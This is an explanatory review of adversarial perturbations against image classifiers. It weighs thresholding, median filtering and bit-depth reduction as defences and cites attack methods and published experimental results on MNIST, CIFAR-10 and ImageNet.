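# Thresholding, median filtering and image gradients as defences against adversarial perturbations

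## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is a defence against it judged?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually small, chosen to make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described the effect in image classifiers. They altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and a network that had recognised the originals labelled the altered copies as ostriches.

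Researchers have since proposed many defences. Some leave the network unchanged and clean the image before the network receives it, often with long-established operations. Thresholding sets each pixel to black or white according to a cutoff. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it. A third operation computes image gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large at edges. Whether any of these helps depends on how the attacker chose the perturbation, how large it may be, and whether the attacker knew about the defence.

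### Images, classifiers and the attacker's search

A greyscale image of h by w pixels is an array of h × w intensities, one per pixel. Most papers scale these so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Image files usually store each number in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range.

A classifier f is a function from that array to a label. A neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y of an image x.

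Most of the experiments in this field use one of three datasets:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 training images.
- CIFAR-10: colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes.
- ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes, which the widely used Inception v3 network takes in at 299 × 299 pixels.

MNIST is a special case because its pixels are "essentially binary", either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A person can therefore still read a digit after quite large changes to its grey levels.

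Szegedy and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as a constrained search. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l, while every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they approximated it. Much later work turns the problem round: it fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and looks inside that budget for the change δ that raises the loss most:

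maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attack that aims for one particular wrong label is targeted, and an attack that settles for any wrong label is untargeted.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial perturbation as one that changes the classifier's answer but not a human annotator's. Experimenters can't get an annotator's answer for every candidate image, so they instead set a budget, which limits the size of the change, and assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label.

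Adversarial perturbations reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on the 0-to-1 scale, to MNIST digits. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the attacker shifts each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the score, and the total rise is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes mostly cancel out. If ε is one grey level, or 1/255, the score rises by about 3m for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and by more than 1,000m for an Inception v3 input, which has 268,203 values. Neural networks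 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. If an attacker changes the pixel intensities of a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, here 0.4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, here 2.

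Suppose another attacker moves all four pixels by 0.25 each. The L2 norm is again 0.5, but the other two norms differ:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |

An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows only the spread-out change, and an L0 budget of 2 allows only the concentrated one. An L∞ attack tends to leave a faint texture over the whole image, whereas an L0 attack leaves a few badly wrong pixels, so a filter that removes one may do little to the other.

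A perturbation budget can only be interpreted if its norm and pixel scale are known. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use an L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a 0-to-255 scale, so it is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale used for MNIST, roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget. They also put a ceiling on the budget, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could reliably identify.

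### Two meanings of "gradient"

The word "gradient" has two unrelated uses in this subject. One is the image gradient, which is the change in intensity from one pixel to the next. In a row of pixels with intensities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the gradient is 0 and then 0.7, and the jump marks an edge. Computing it requires only the image.

The loss gradient, written ∇ₓJ(x, y), is the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to each input pixel. An attacker uses it to find which way to change each pixel to make the classifier more wrong. Computing it requires the network and a label as well as the image. On a blank wall, the image gradient is near zero, but the loss gradient can be large. Attacks use the loss gradient, while defences that look for edges or suspiciously busy regions use the image gradient.

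### The standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the loss gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and spends the whole L∞ budget on every pixel:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The method brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever would raise the loss. This takes a single backward pass through the network. The method is crude because it treats the loss as linear all the way to the edge of the budget, but with ε = 0.25 it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits.

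Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into a loop, the basic iterative method (BIM). It takes a small step of size α, recomputes the loss gradient at the new point and steps again, clipping the image after every step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. In their experiments each step changed a pixel by one grey level. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues use it, is the same loop started from a random point within ε of the original image. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on loss gradients alone will do much better.

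Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to looking for the smallest change that works. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. The term g stops falling once the target leads by a margin κ that the attacker chooses, and a search over the weight c finds the smallest value that still produces the wrong label. Their L∞ version penalises every pixel change above a limit and keeps lowering the limit until the search fails. Their L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least. All three reached their target label on every image they tried from the three datasets. On ImageNet they could obtain any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. The margin κ is of some interest here, since an attacker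 who expects a filter to wear the perturbation down can raise κ and pay for it with a larger change.

The saliency-map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), makes large changes to a few pixels. It computes how each class's output responds to each pixel, then scores pixels by how much brightening them would raise the target class and lower the rest. It sets the best pair of pixels to full intensity, recomputes the scores and repeats. It uses pairs because a single pixel seldom raises the target and lowers the other classes at once. On MNIST it reached the chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Searching all pairs is too slow for ImageNet, and Carlini and Wagner reported that the attack failed there.

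An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels the attacker can set freely. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed one as a sticker and placed it on a table beside a banana. This changed a network's output from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

### Where the filter sits, and what it has to do

A filter T takes an image and returns an image. The defended system outputs f(T(x)) where the undefended one would output f(x). A useful filter has to meet two conditions:

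- On an attacked image x′ whose correct label is y, it restores the right answer: f(T(x′)) = y.
- On a clean image x, it leaves the answer alone: f(T(x)) = f(x).

Preserving a classifier's answers on clean images conflicts with correcting its answers on attacked ones. A filter that changes nothing preserves every answer on clean images but corrects none on attacked images. A filter that discards more detail to remove the perturbation is also likely to discard more of what the classifier needs.

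Kurakin and colleagues measure how well a transformation T undoes an attack by its destruction rate. This is the share of images the classifier gets right again after T, out of those it got right when clean and wrong when attacked. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 clean images, an attack fools it on 80 of those, and a filter corrects 60 of the 80. The destruction rate is 60/80, or 75%. It would still be 75% if the filter also cut the number of correct answers on clean images from 90 to 70, so a filter's results on clean images must be reported as well.

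Most papers report two accuracies for the whole system, including the filter. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Experimenters cannot test every perturbation, so they run some attacks and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

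In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images so that it would learn to resist them, a method called adversarial training. This network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. With the budget held fixed, its accuracy fell as the attacker's effort increased, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

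Averaging accuracy over attacks also hides weakness. If one attack fools a system on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can use both fools it on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most damaging attack for each image before averaging over the images.

### What the attacker knows

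NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it images and observe its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. A black-box attacker can compute a perturbation on a substitute model, and it often also works on the target. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD perturbations computed on the network itself, and 64.2% against those computed on an independently trained copy.

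For filters, it matters more whether the attacker knows that T exists. An oblivious attack targets f alone, and the defender then applies T to the result. An adaptive attack targets f and T together by searching for a δ that makes f(T(x + δ)) wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defender has fully specified the defence and is limited only by the stated threat model.

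NIST's definition of white-box covers adaptive attacks, but in many experiments the attacker knows every weight of the classifier and nothing about the filter. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran eleven such attacks in *Feature Squeezing*, where they use filters mainly to detect attacks. They call these attacks static and say that robustness against an adaptive attacker needs further study. In filter papers, "white-box" may therefore describe only the attacker's access to the classifier.

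Success against an oblivious attacker, who is unaware of the defence, is very little evidence of security according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which calls it "an absolute bare-minimum". The paper relies on Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that tells designers to assume the enemy knows the method. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system, as a cryptographic key is. A fixed median filter hardly qualifies, because there are only a few sensible window sizes and an attacker can prepare for each of them. Oblivious tests are still useful because they show which perturbations a filter removes, and a filter that fails them needs no further testing.

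Adaptive tests are harder to run well. With thresholding, for example, a small change to a pixel has no effect on the output unless the pixel crosses the cutoff, so the loss gradient through the filter is zero almost everywhere and can't guide attacks such as FGSM or PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of safety, because the harmful perturbations may all still exist even when the usual way of finding them fails. Attackers can get around the problem with methods such as BPDA, which uses the real filter in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the loss gradient.

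Even a defence that has passed an adaptive test may fail a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences and whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, so running a standard set of attacks is not enough to evaluate a defence.

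## Why did researchers expect image filters to remove adversarial noise?

Researchers had three reasons to put filters in front of classifiers. Adversarial perturbations look like the noise from a camera sensor or a bad transmission, which engineers designed blurs and median filters to remove. Perturbations also seem to sit in fine detail, which people hardly use to recognise objects. Lastly, a filter turns many inputs into the same output, so an attacker should have fewer distinct images to choose from. Early experiments were encouraging, at least on handwritten digits.

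### The early filter experiments

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) attacked several small MNIST networks and then applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A blur 11 pixels wide cut their convolutional network's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. They concluded that adversarial noise lies mostly in high frequencies, meaning fine detail.

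They also trained a small network to clean attacked digits, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors. But when they attacked the cleaner and the classifier together, they needed a smaller change than when they attacked the classifier alone. For the convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (2017, first posted in March 2016), Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues wanted to use adversarial perturbations to build a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from bots. People would recognise its pictures easily, but neural networks would get them wrong. In this setting, the website is the attacker, and a bot that filters the pictures is the defender.

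Researchers first checked how easily a bot could remove existing perturbations. They attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and ImageNet, using FGSM and the slower search of Szegedy and colleagues, and tried a range of filters. The table gives the share of attacked images for which the most useful filters restored the correct label.

| Images and filter | Szegedy and colleagues' search | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
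| MNIST, threshold at half the intensity range | 95% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 median | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, 5 × 5 median | 16.2% | 60.8% |

Thresholding was clearly best for digits, but it doesn't carry over to colour photographs in general, where the 5 × 5 median did best. In a CAPTCHA, the attacker is the one using the filter. Osadchy and colleagues wanted bots to pass at most 1.5% of the time, so a filter that worked on 16.2% of images ruined the CAPTCHA. For someone defending a classifier, the same 16.2% means that more than four in five attacks still succeed.

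They then built what they called immutable adversarial noise. Their procedure repeats small FGSM steps towards a chosen wrong label until the network assigns that label with enough confidence (0.8 in their experiments), then applies a 5 × 5 median filter. If filtering restores the correct label, the procedure increases the step size and starts another round; otherwise it stops. This took about a second per image.

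The median filter restored none of 1,000 such images, but the procedure guarantees that result. Six other filters, including averaging, Gaussian blur and wavelet denoising, give more informative results because the procedure had never used them. None restored more than 0.3% of the images. People could still recognise the objects. In a test with 472 participants, those who had to match the object to one of twelve candidate pictures chose correctly 86.7% of the time.

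### Random changes cancel and chosen changes add up

Osadchy and colleagues explained the median filter's success against FGSM partly by saying that the perturbation looked like salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of scattered black and white pixels. Such noise leaves most pixels intact, so the median of a small window is usually a correct value. The FGSM perturbation is only superficially similar, because it shifts nearly every pixel by ε and a window may therefore contain no correct value. Attacks that change only a few pixels, such as JSMA, are more like salt-and-pepper noise.

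Adversarial perturbations also differ from sensor noise in how their pixel changes combine. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker's changes all raise the score, while random changes mostly cancel. Suppose for simplicity that every weight has size m. An attacker who shifts all n pixel values by ε raises the score by εmn. If each pixel instead moves by +ε or −ε at random, it is equally likely to add εm to the score or subtract it, so the average total is zero. The variances add up to nε²m², so the total typically has size εm√n, which is smaller than the attacker's total by a factor of √n.

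With ε at one grey level (1/255), the figures are:

| Input | n | Typical random change in score | Chosen change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.11m | 3.1m |
| Inception v3 photograph | 268,203 | 2.0m | 1,052m |

If the weights differ in size, the ratio is somewhat smaller but still grows with √n.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d input values, a change in a random direction must usually be about √d times as long as the shortest change that flips the label before it flips the label too. They extended this result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat.

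Neural networks behave much as the linear case predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a network on MNIST digits with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel barely protected it against adversarial noise of the same size. The network misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% without such training. Training on FGSM images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Averaging a 3 × 3 window reduces independent random errors to a third of their size, because they partly cancel. If an attacker raises all nine pixels by ε, however, the average also rises by ε, and the filter removes none of the perturbation. If the attacker's changes alternate in sign like a chessboard, the average changes by only ε/9. How much an averaging filter removes therefore depends on how quickly the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel, and a perturbation that looks noisy may not vary quickly enough.

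### Do perturbations lie in fine detail?

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and sharp edges. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves and discards the high-frequency ones, and a blur does roughly the same.

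In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequency spectra of PGD perturbations. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They therefore had proportionally more fine detail than natural images, whose energy is mostly in low frequencies. Adversarial training alone made the perturbations' spectrum resemble that of natural images, so a low-pass filter would leave most of their energy in place.

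Low-pass filtering isn't a safe defence even for the ordinary network, whose adversarial perturbations tend towards high frequencies. Yin and colleagues added single-frequency wave patterns to images and found the network highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They argue that an attacker who searches only the lower frequencies should therefore find errors easily, and they expect any defence that only removes high frequencies to fail against a worst-case attack.

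The frequencies that matter most also depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most affect the classifier's output. These were high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle frequencies for networks trained on ImageNet or its reduced version, Tiny ImageNet. They confirmed the difference with attacks confined to one frequency at a time.

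Maiya and colleagues also explain how researchers came to believe that adversarial noise is high-frequency. Blurring and JPEG compression had some early success as defences, mostly on CIFAR-10, so researchers inferred that the perturbation was in the high frequencies those operations removed. Removing low frequencies instead is hard to test, because it also removes much of what identifies the object. When Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest band missing, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet.

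Recent results are mixed. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied low-pass filters of increasing width to CIFAR-10 images that had already been attacked with PGD. As the filter let in more detail, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Filtering therefore helped, but even at the best setting the networks misclassified most of the images. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, began to fail at lower frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, depend on middle and high frequencies. *FeatureLens* (2025) still uses high-frequency energy as one of its signs of an attack.

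However, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes PGD attacks on models that take both images and text, with perturbations restricted to either low or high frequencies. The low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79% of samples and the high-frequency attacks on 82%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) builds perturbations through an image generator instead of pixel by pixel, and they are almost purely low-frequency.

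These findings don't fully agree. Chen and colleagues found that convolutional networks were harmed mainly by middle and high frequencies on Tiny ImageNet as well, whereas Maiya and colleagues found that low to middle frequencies caused the harm there. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found Tiny ImageNet models more vulnerable at low frequencies. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Filtering a finished perturbation shows which of its frequencies fooled the model, while confining a new attack to one band shows what an attacker could do there. The second test matters more to a defender, since an attacker who meets a low-pass filter can move to lower frequencies.

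### Perturbations can carry useful features

The case for discarding fine detail also assumes that the classifier can do without it. People mostly can, but networks rely on it to some extent when they classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images that kept only the highest frequencies. A person could see almost nothing in these images, yet the networks reached over 50% accuracy on 1,000 classes.

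Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, went further and argued that perturbations work by altering patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted δ for each image:

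average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps on clean images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might slightly perturb a picture of a dog until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered images with their true labels.

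| How they chose the new labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because, when every dog is labelled "cat", the visible content of the training images consistently matches the wrong label, so the network can only have learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations. With random labels, the visible content may have provided a little correct information.

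If a perturbation works by changing features that also help classify clean images, "noise" is a misleading name for it, and a filter that removes it may also remove evidence the classifier relies on. Removing non-robust features can still make a classifier safer. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 images to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. But they needed a robust network to identify those features, and a fixed blur or threshold is applied without that information.

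The account doesn't cover every perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that exploit no useful features. A filter might remove the perturbations in those images with less loss of clean accuracy.

### Does merging inputs leave the attacker fewer choices?

Xu and colleagues argue instead that the space of possible images is unnecessarily large, which gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. A filter that maps many images to one reduces the number of ways. This argument doesn't depend on what perturbations look like. Xu and colleagues call the approach feature squeezing and count median smoothing as a form of it because it makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

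Thresholding cuts the possible values of a greyscale pixel from 256 to two, which reduces the number of possible images for an MNIST digit from about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ to about 10²³⁶. It cuts the possible values of a colour pixel from about 16 million to eight.

But an attacker needs only one image that works, and 10²³⁶ is still far too many for a defender to check. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that if an attacker can move only within a random subspace of k dimensions out of d, the smallest successful change grows by a factor of about √(d/k). Removing 99% of the dimensions therefore makes an invisible change about ten times as large, and it may still be hard to see. The true gain may be smaller, because a filter's designer keeps the directions that recognition depends on, not random ones.

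A filter's success also depends more on where the adversarial images lie than on how many there are. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised filter that leaves clean images alone and shrinks any change made to them. It works well when the adversarial images lie near the limit of how much the attacker may change the image, because shrinking the change brings them back to the correct side of the class boundary. It fails if even a thin region of adversarial images extends close to the clean image. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used a bilateral filter, a blur that preserves edges, in both training and testing. On its own, this filter raised accuracy under an L∞ attack from 0.2% to only 1.0%, and under an L2 attack from 1.3% to 11.9%.

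Merging also creates weak points at the boundaries between groups of inputs. Xu and colleagues give an example for thresholding at 0.5. An attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which a person sees as a plain grey square. The threshold turns each 0.49 into black and each 0.51 into white, so the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

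## When does thresholding undo a perturbation?

Thresholding turns every pixel below a chosen grey level black and every other pixel white. This undoes a perturbation unless it pushes a pixel across the threshold, in which case the pixel flips between black and white. An attacker can therefore affect only pixels whose values are close enough to the threshold for the allowed perturbation to carry them across. The number of such pixels depends mostly on the images. With a threshold in the middle of the range, MNIST has few of them, while photographs have more because their pixels take values across the whole range.

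### The margin rule

A binary filter with cutoff t replaces each pixel intensity x with

T(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and 0 if x < t

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. Thresholding undoes the change to any pixel that was originally darker than t − ε or at least as bright as t + ε, because the attacker cannot move it across the cutoff t. Only the remaining pixels, those within ε of the cutoff, can flip, and each flip changes the filter's output by 1, the full range from black to white.

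Here are four pixels with a cutoff of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Attacked | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Original, thresholded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacked, thresholded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The filter removes the changes to pixels 1 and 2 but more than triples the changes to pixels 3 and 4. In effect, it turns an L∞ attack into an L0 attack, because the attacker can no longer make small changes everywhere but can make full-size changes to a limited set of pixels. If that set is empty, the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack, so no attack within the budget can succeed.

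The margin rule doesn't apply to the soft-thresholding that Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) tried on photographs in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*. Their method shrinks the coefficients of a wavelet transform, which describes the image as a sum of small localised waves.

### Why digits suit the filter

In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). If the threshold is 0.5 and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, the attacker can therefore push about 47 of the 784 pixels across the threshold, compared with about 470 if intensities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

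One reason for this is how the dataset was made. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that MNIST's digits had already been binarised, a routine step in handwriting recognition, before they entered the dataset. The paper approximated this step with Otsu's method, which chooses a cutoff for each image by dividing its pixels into a dark group and a light one. It suggests that a network trained on nearly binary images makes errors when given greys, and that this may explain almost all the effectiveness of adversarial images. That explanation can't hold for photographs, because networks trained on them see every shade and attackers still fool them with even smaller changes.

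### The feature-squeezing experiment

Xu and colleagues tested thresholding, median filtering and other filters on a seven-layer convolutional network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and, for ImageNet, a MobileNet, which is a small network designed for phones. For each dataset, they attacked the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly.

Xu and colleagues used eleven attacks. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. DeepFool is an L2 attack that repeatedly approximates the nearest class boundary as flat and steps towards it. The other eight came from running JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's L∞, L2 and L0 attacks twice each, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They chose settings that made the network misclassify images with high confidence, and saved the attacked images with the usual eight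 bits per value. They left out DeepFool on MNIST, because people could not recognise its images, and JSMA on ImageNet, because it ran out of memory.

On MNIST, thresholding at 0.5 gave these results against oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the next-class target and the second is for the least-likely target.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with thresholding |
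|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 54% | 92% |
| BIM | 0.30 | 9% | 87% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.25, 0.28 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.66, 0.73 | 0%, 0% | 83%, 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| JSMA | 1.00, 1.00 | 27%, 40% | 50%, 49% |

Accuracy on clean digits barely moved, from 99.43% to 99.33%. Averaged over the ten attacks, accuracy on attacked digits rose from 13.0% to 62.7%.

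The margin rule explains most of the pattern. As Xu and colleagues note, a change of 0.3 can't flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, and nearly all MNIST pixels start in those ranges. The L2 attacks changed some pixels by more than 0.5, which is enough to flip even a pure black or white pixel, and thresholding corrected fewer of these attacks. The L0 attacks moved about one pixel in twenty from one end of the range to the other, and thresholding doesn't correct those pixels.

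These results agree with the high correction rates that Osadchy and colleagues had found for thresholded digits. Neither experiment involved an attacker who knew about the filter.

### Rounding to more than two levels

Thresholding a colour photograph leaves only eight possible colours, so Xu and colleagues used a gentler version for colour images. Bit-depth reduction to i bits multiplies each intensity by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1 again. The remaining levels are

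Δ = 1/(2^i − 1)

apart, with a cutoff halfway between each pair of neighbours. At one bit, Δ is 1 and the only cutoff is 0.5, so the operation is the same as the binary filter.

The margin rule holds at every cutoff. With more levels, a pixel that crosses a cutoff changes by only Δ, the gap between levels, instead of by the full range, but more pixels lie close to a cutoff. Every pixel is within Δ/2 of a cutoff, so an attacker whose perturbation budget exceeds Δ/2 can change every pixel of the filtered image.

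At four bits, Δ is 1/15 of the range, or 17 grey levels. Apart from shorter groups at the two ends of the scale, the filter gives every run of 17 neighbouring values the same output. Suppose an attacker brightens a pixel by 2 grey levels. The pixel crosses a cutoff only if it had one of the top two values in its group. If all values are equally common, the probability of this is 2/17, and the output then jumps by 17 levels. The average change in the output is therefore

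(2/17) × 17 = 2 grey levels

The filter erases a change of 2 in 15 pixels out of 17 and enlarges it to 17 in the other two, so the average change is still 2. The same calculation gives an average change of ε for any step size Δ, because a pixel crosses a threshold with probability ε/Δ and then jumps by Δ. The L2 norm of the perturbation grows, however. The average squared change rises from 4 to (2/17) × 17² = 34, so the norm is about 2.9 times as large after the filter as before.

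On average, therefore, rounding doesn't protect a linear classifier. If all its weights have size m, a 2-level attack on a photograph at Inception v3's input size raises the score by about 2,104m without a filter. With four-bit rounding, the average rise is the same, and individual rises typically differ from it by only about 11m, because random differences in which pixels cross a cutoff largely cancel over so many pixels.

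The attacker doesn't need to know about the filter either. Rounding never reverses the order of two intensities, so shifting each pixel by the full budget in the direction given by the sign of its weight still gives the highest score the attacker can reach.

Thresholding has an advantage on MNIST because few pixels have values near the cutoff. A perturbation can flip only about a tenth as many pixels as it could if the values were evenly spread. Photographs have no similarly sparse range of values in which to place fifteen cutoffs.

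Neural networks are only roughly linear, and rounding worked better against Xu and colleagues' oblivious attacks than this calculation suggests. The table gives accuracy for each attack, with two figures for attacks that had two targets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no filter | 5 bits | 4 bits | ImageNet, no filter | 5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15% | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
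| BIM | 8% | 13% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0%, 0% | 12%, 19% | 69%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 33%, 60% | 66%, 79% |
| DeepFool | 2% | 40% | 72% | 11% | 21% | 44% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0%, 0% | 40%, 47% | 84%, 84% | 10%, 3% | 68%, 66% | 84%, 82% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 7%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 7%, 18% | 38%, 67% |
| JSMA | 0%, 0% | 21%, 17% | 23%, 20% | – | – | – |
| Average over attacks | 2.3% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 2.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% |
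| Clean images | 94.8% | 94.6% | 93.1% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.0% |

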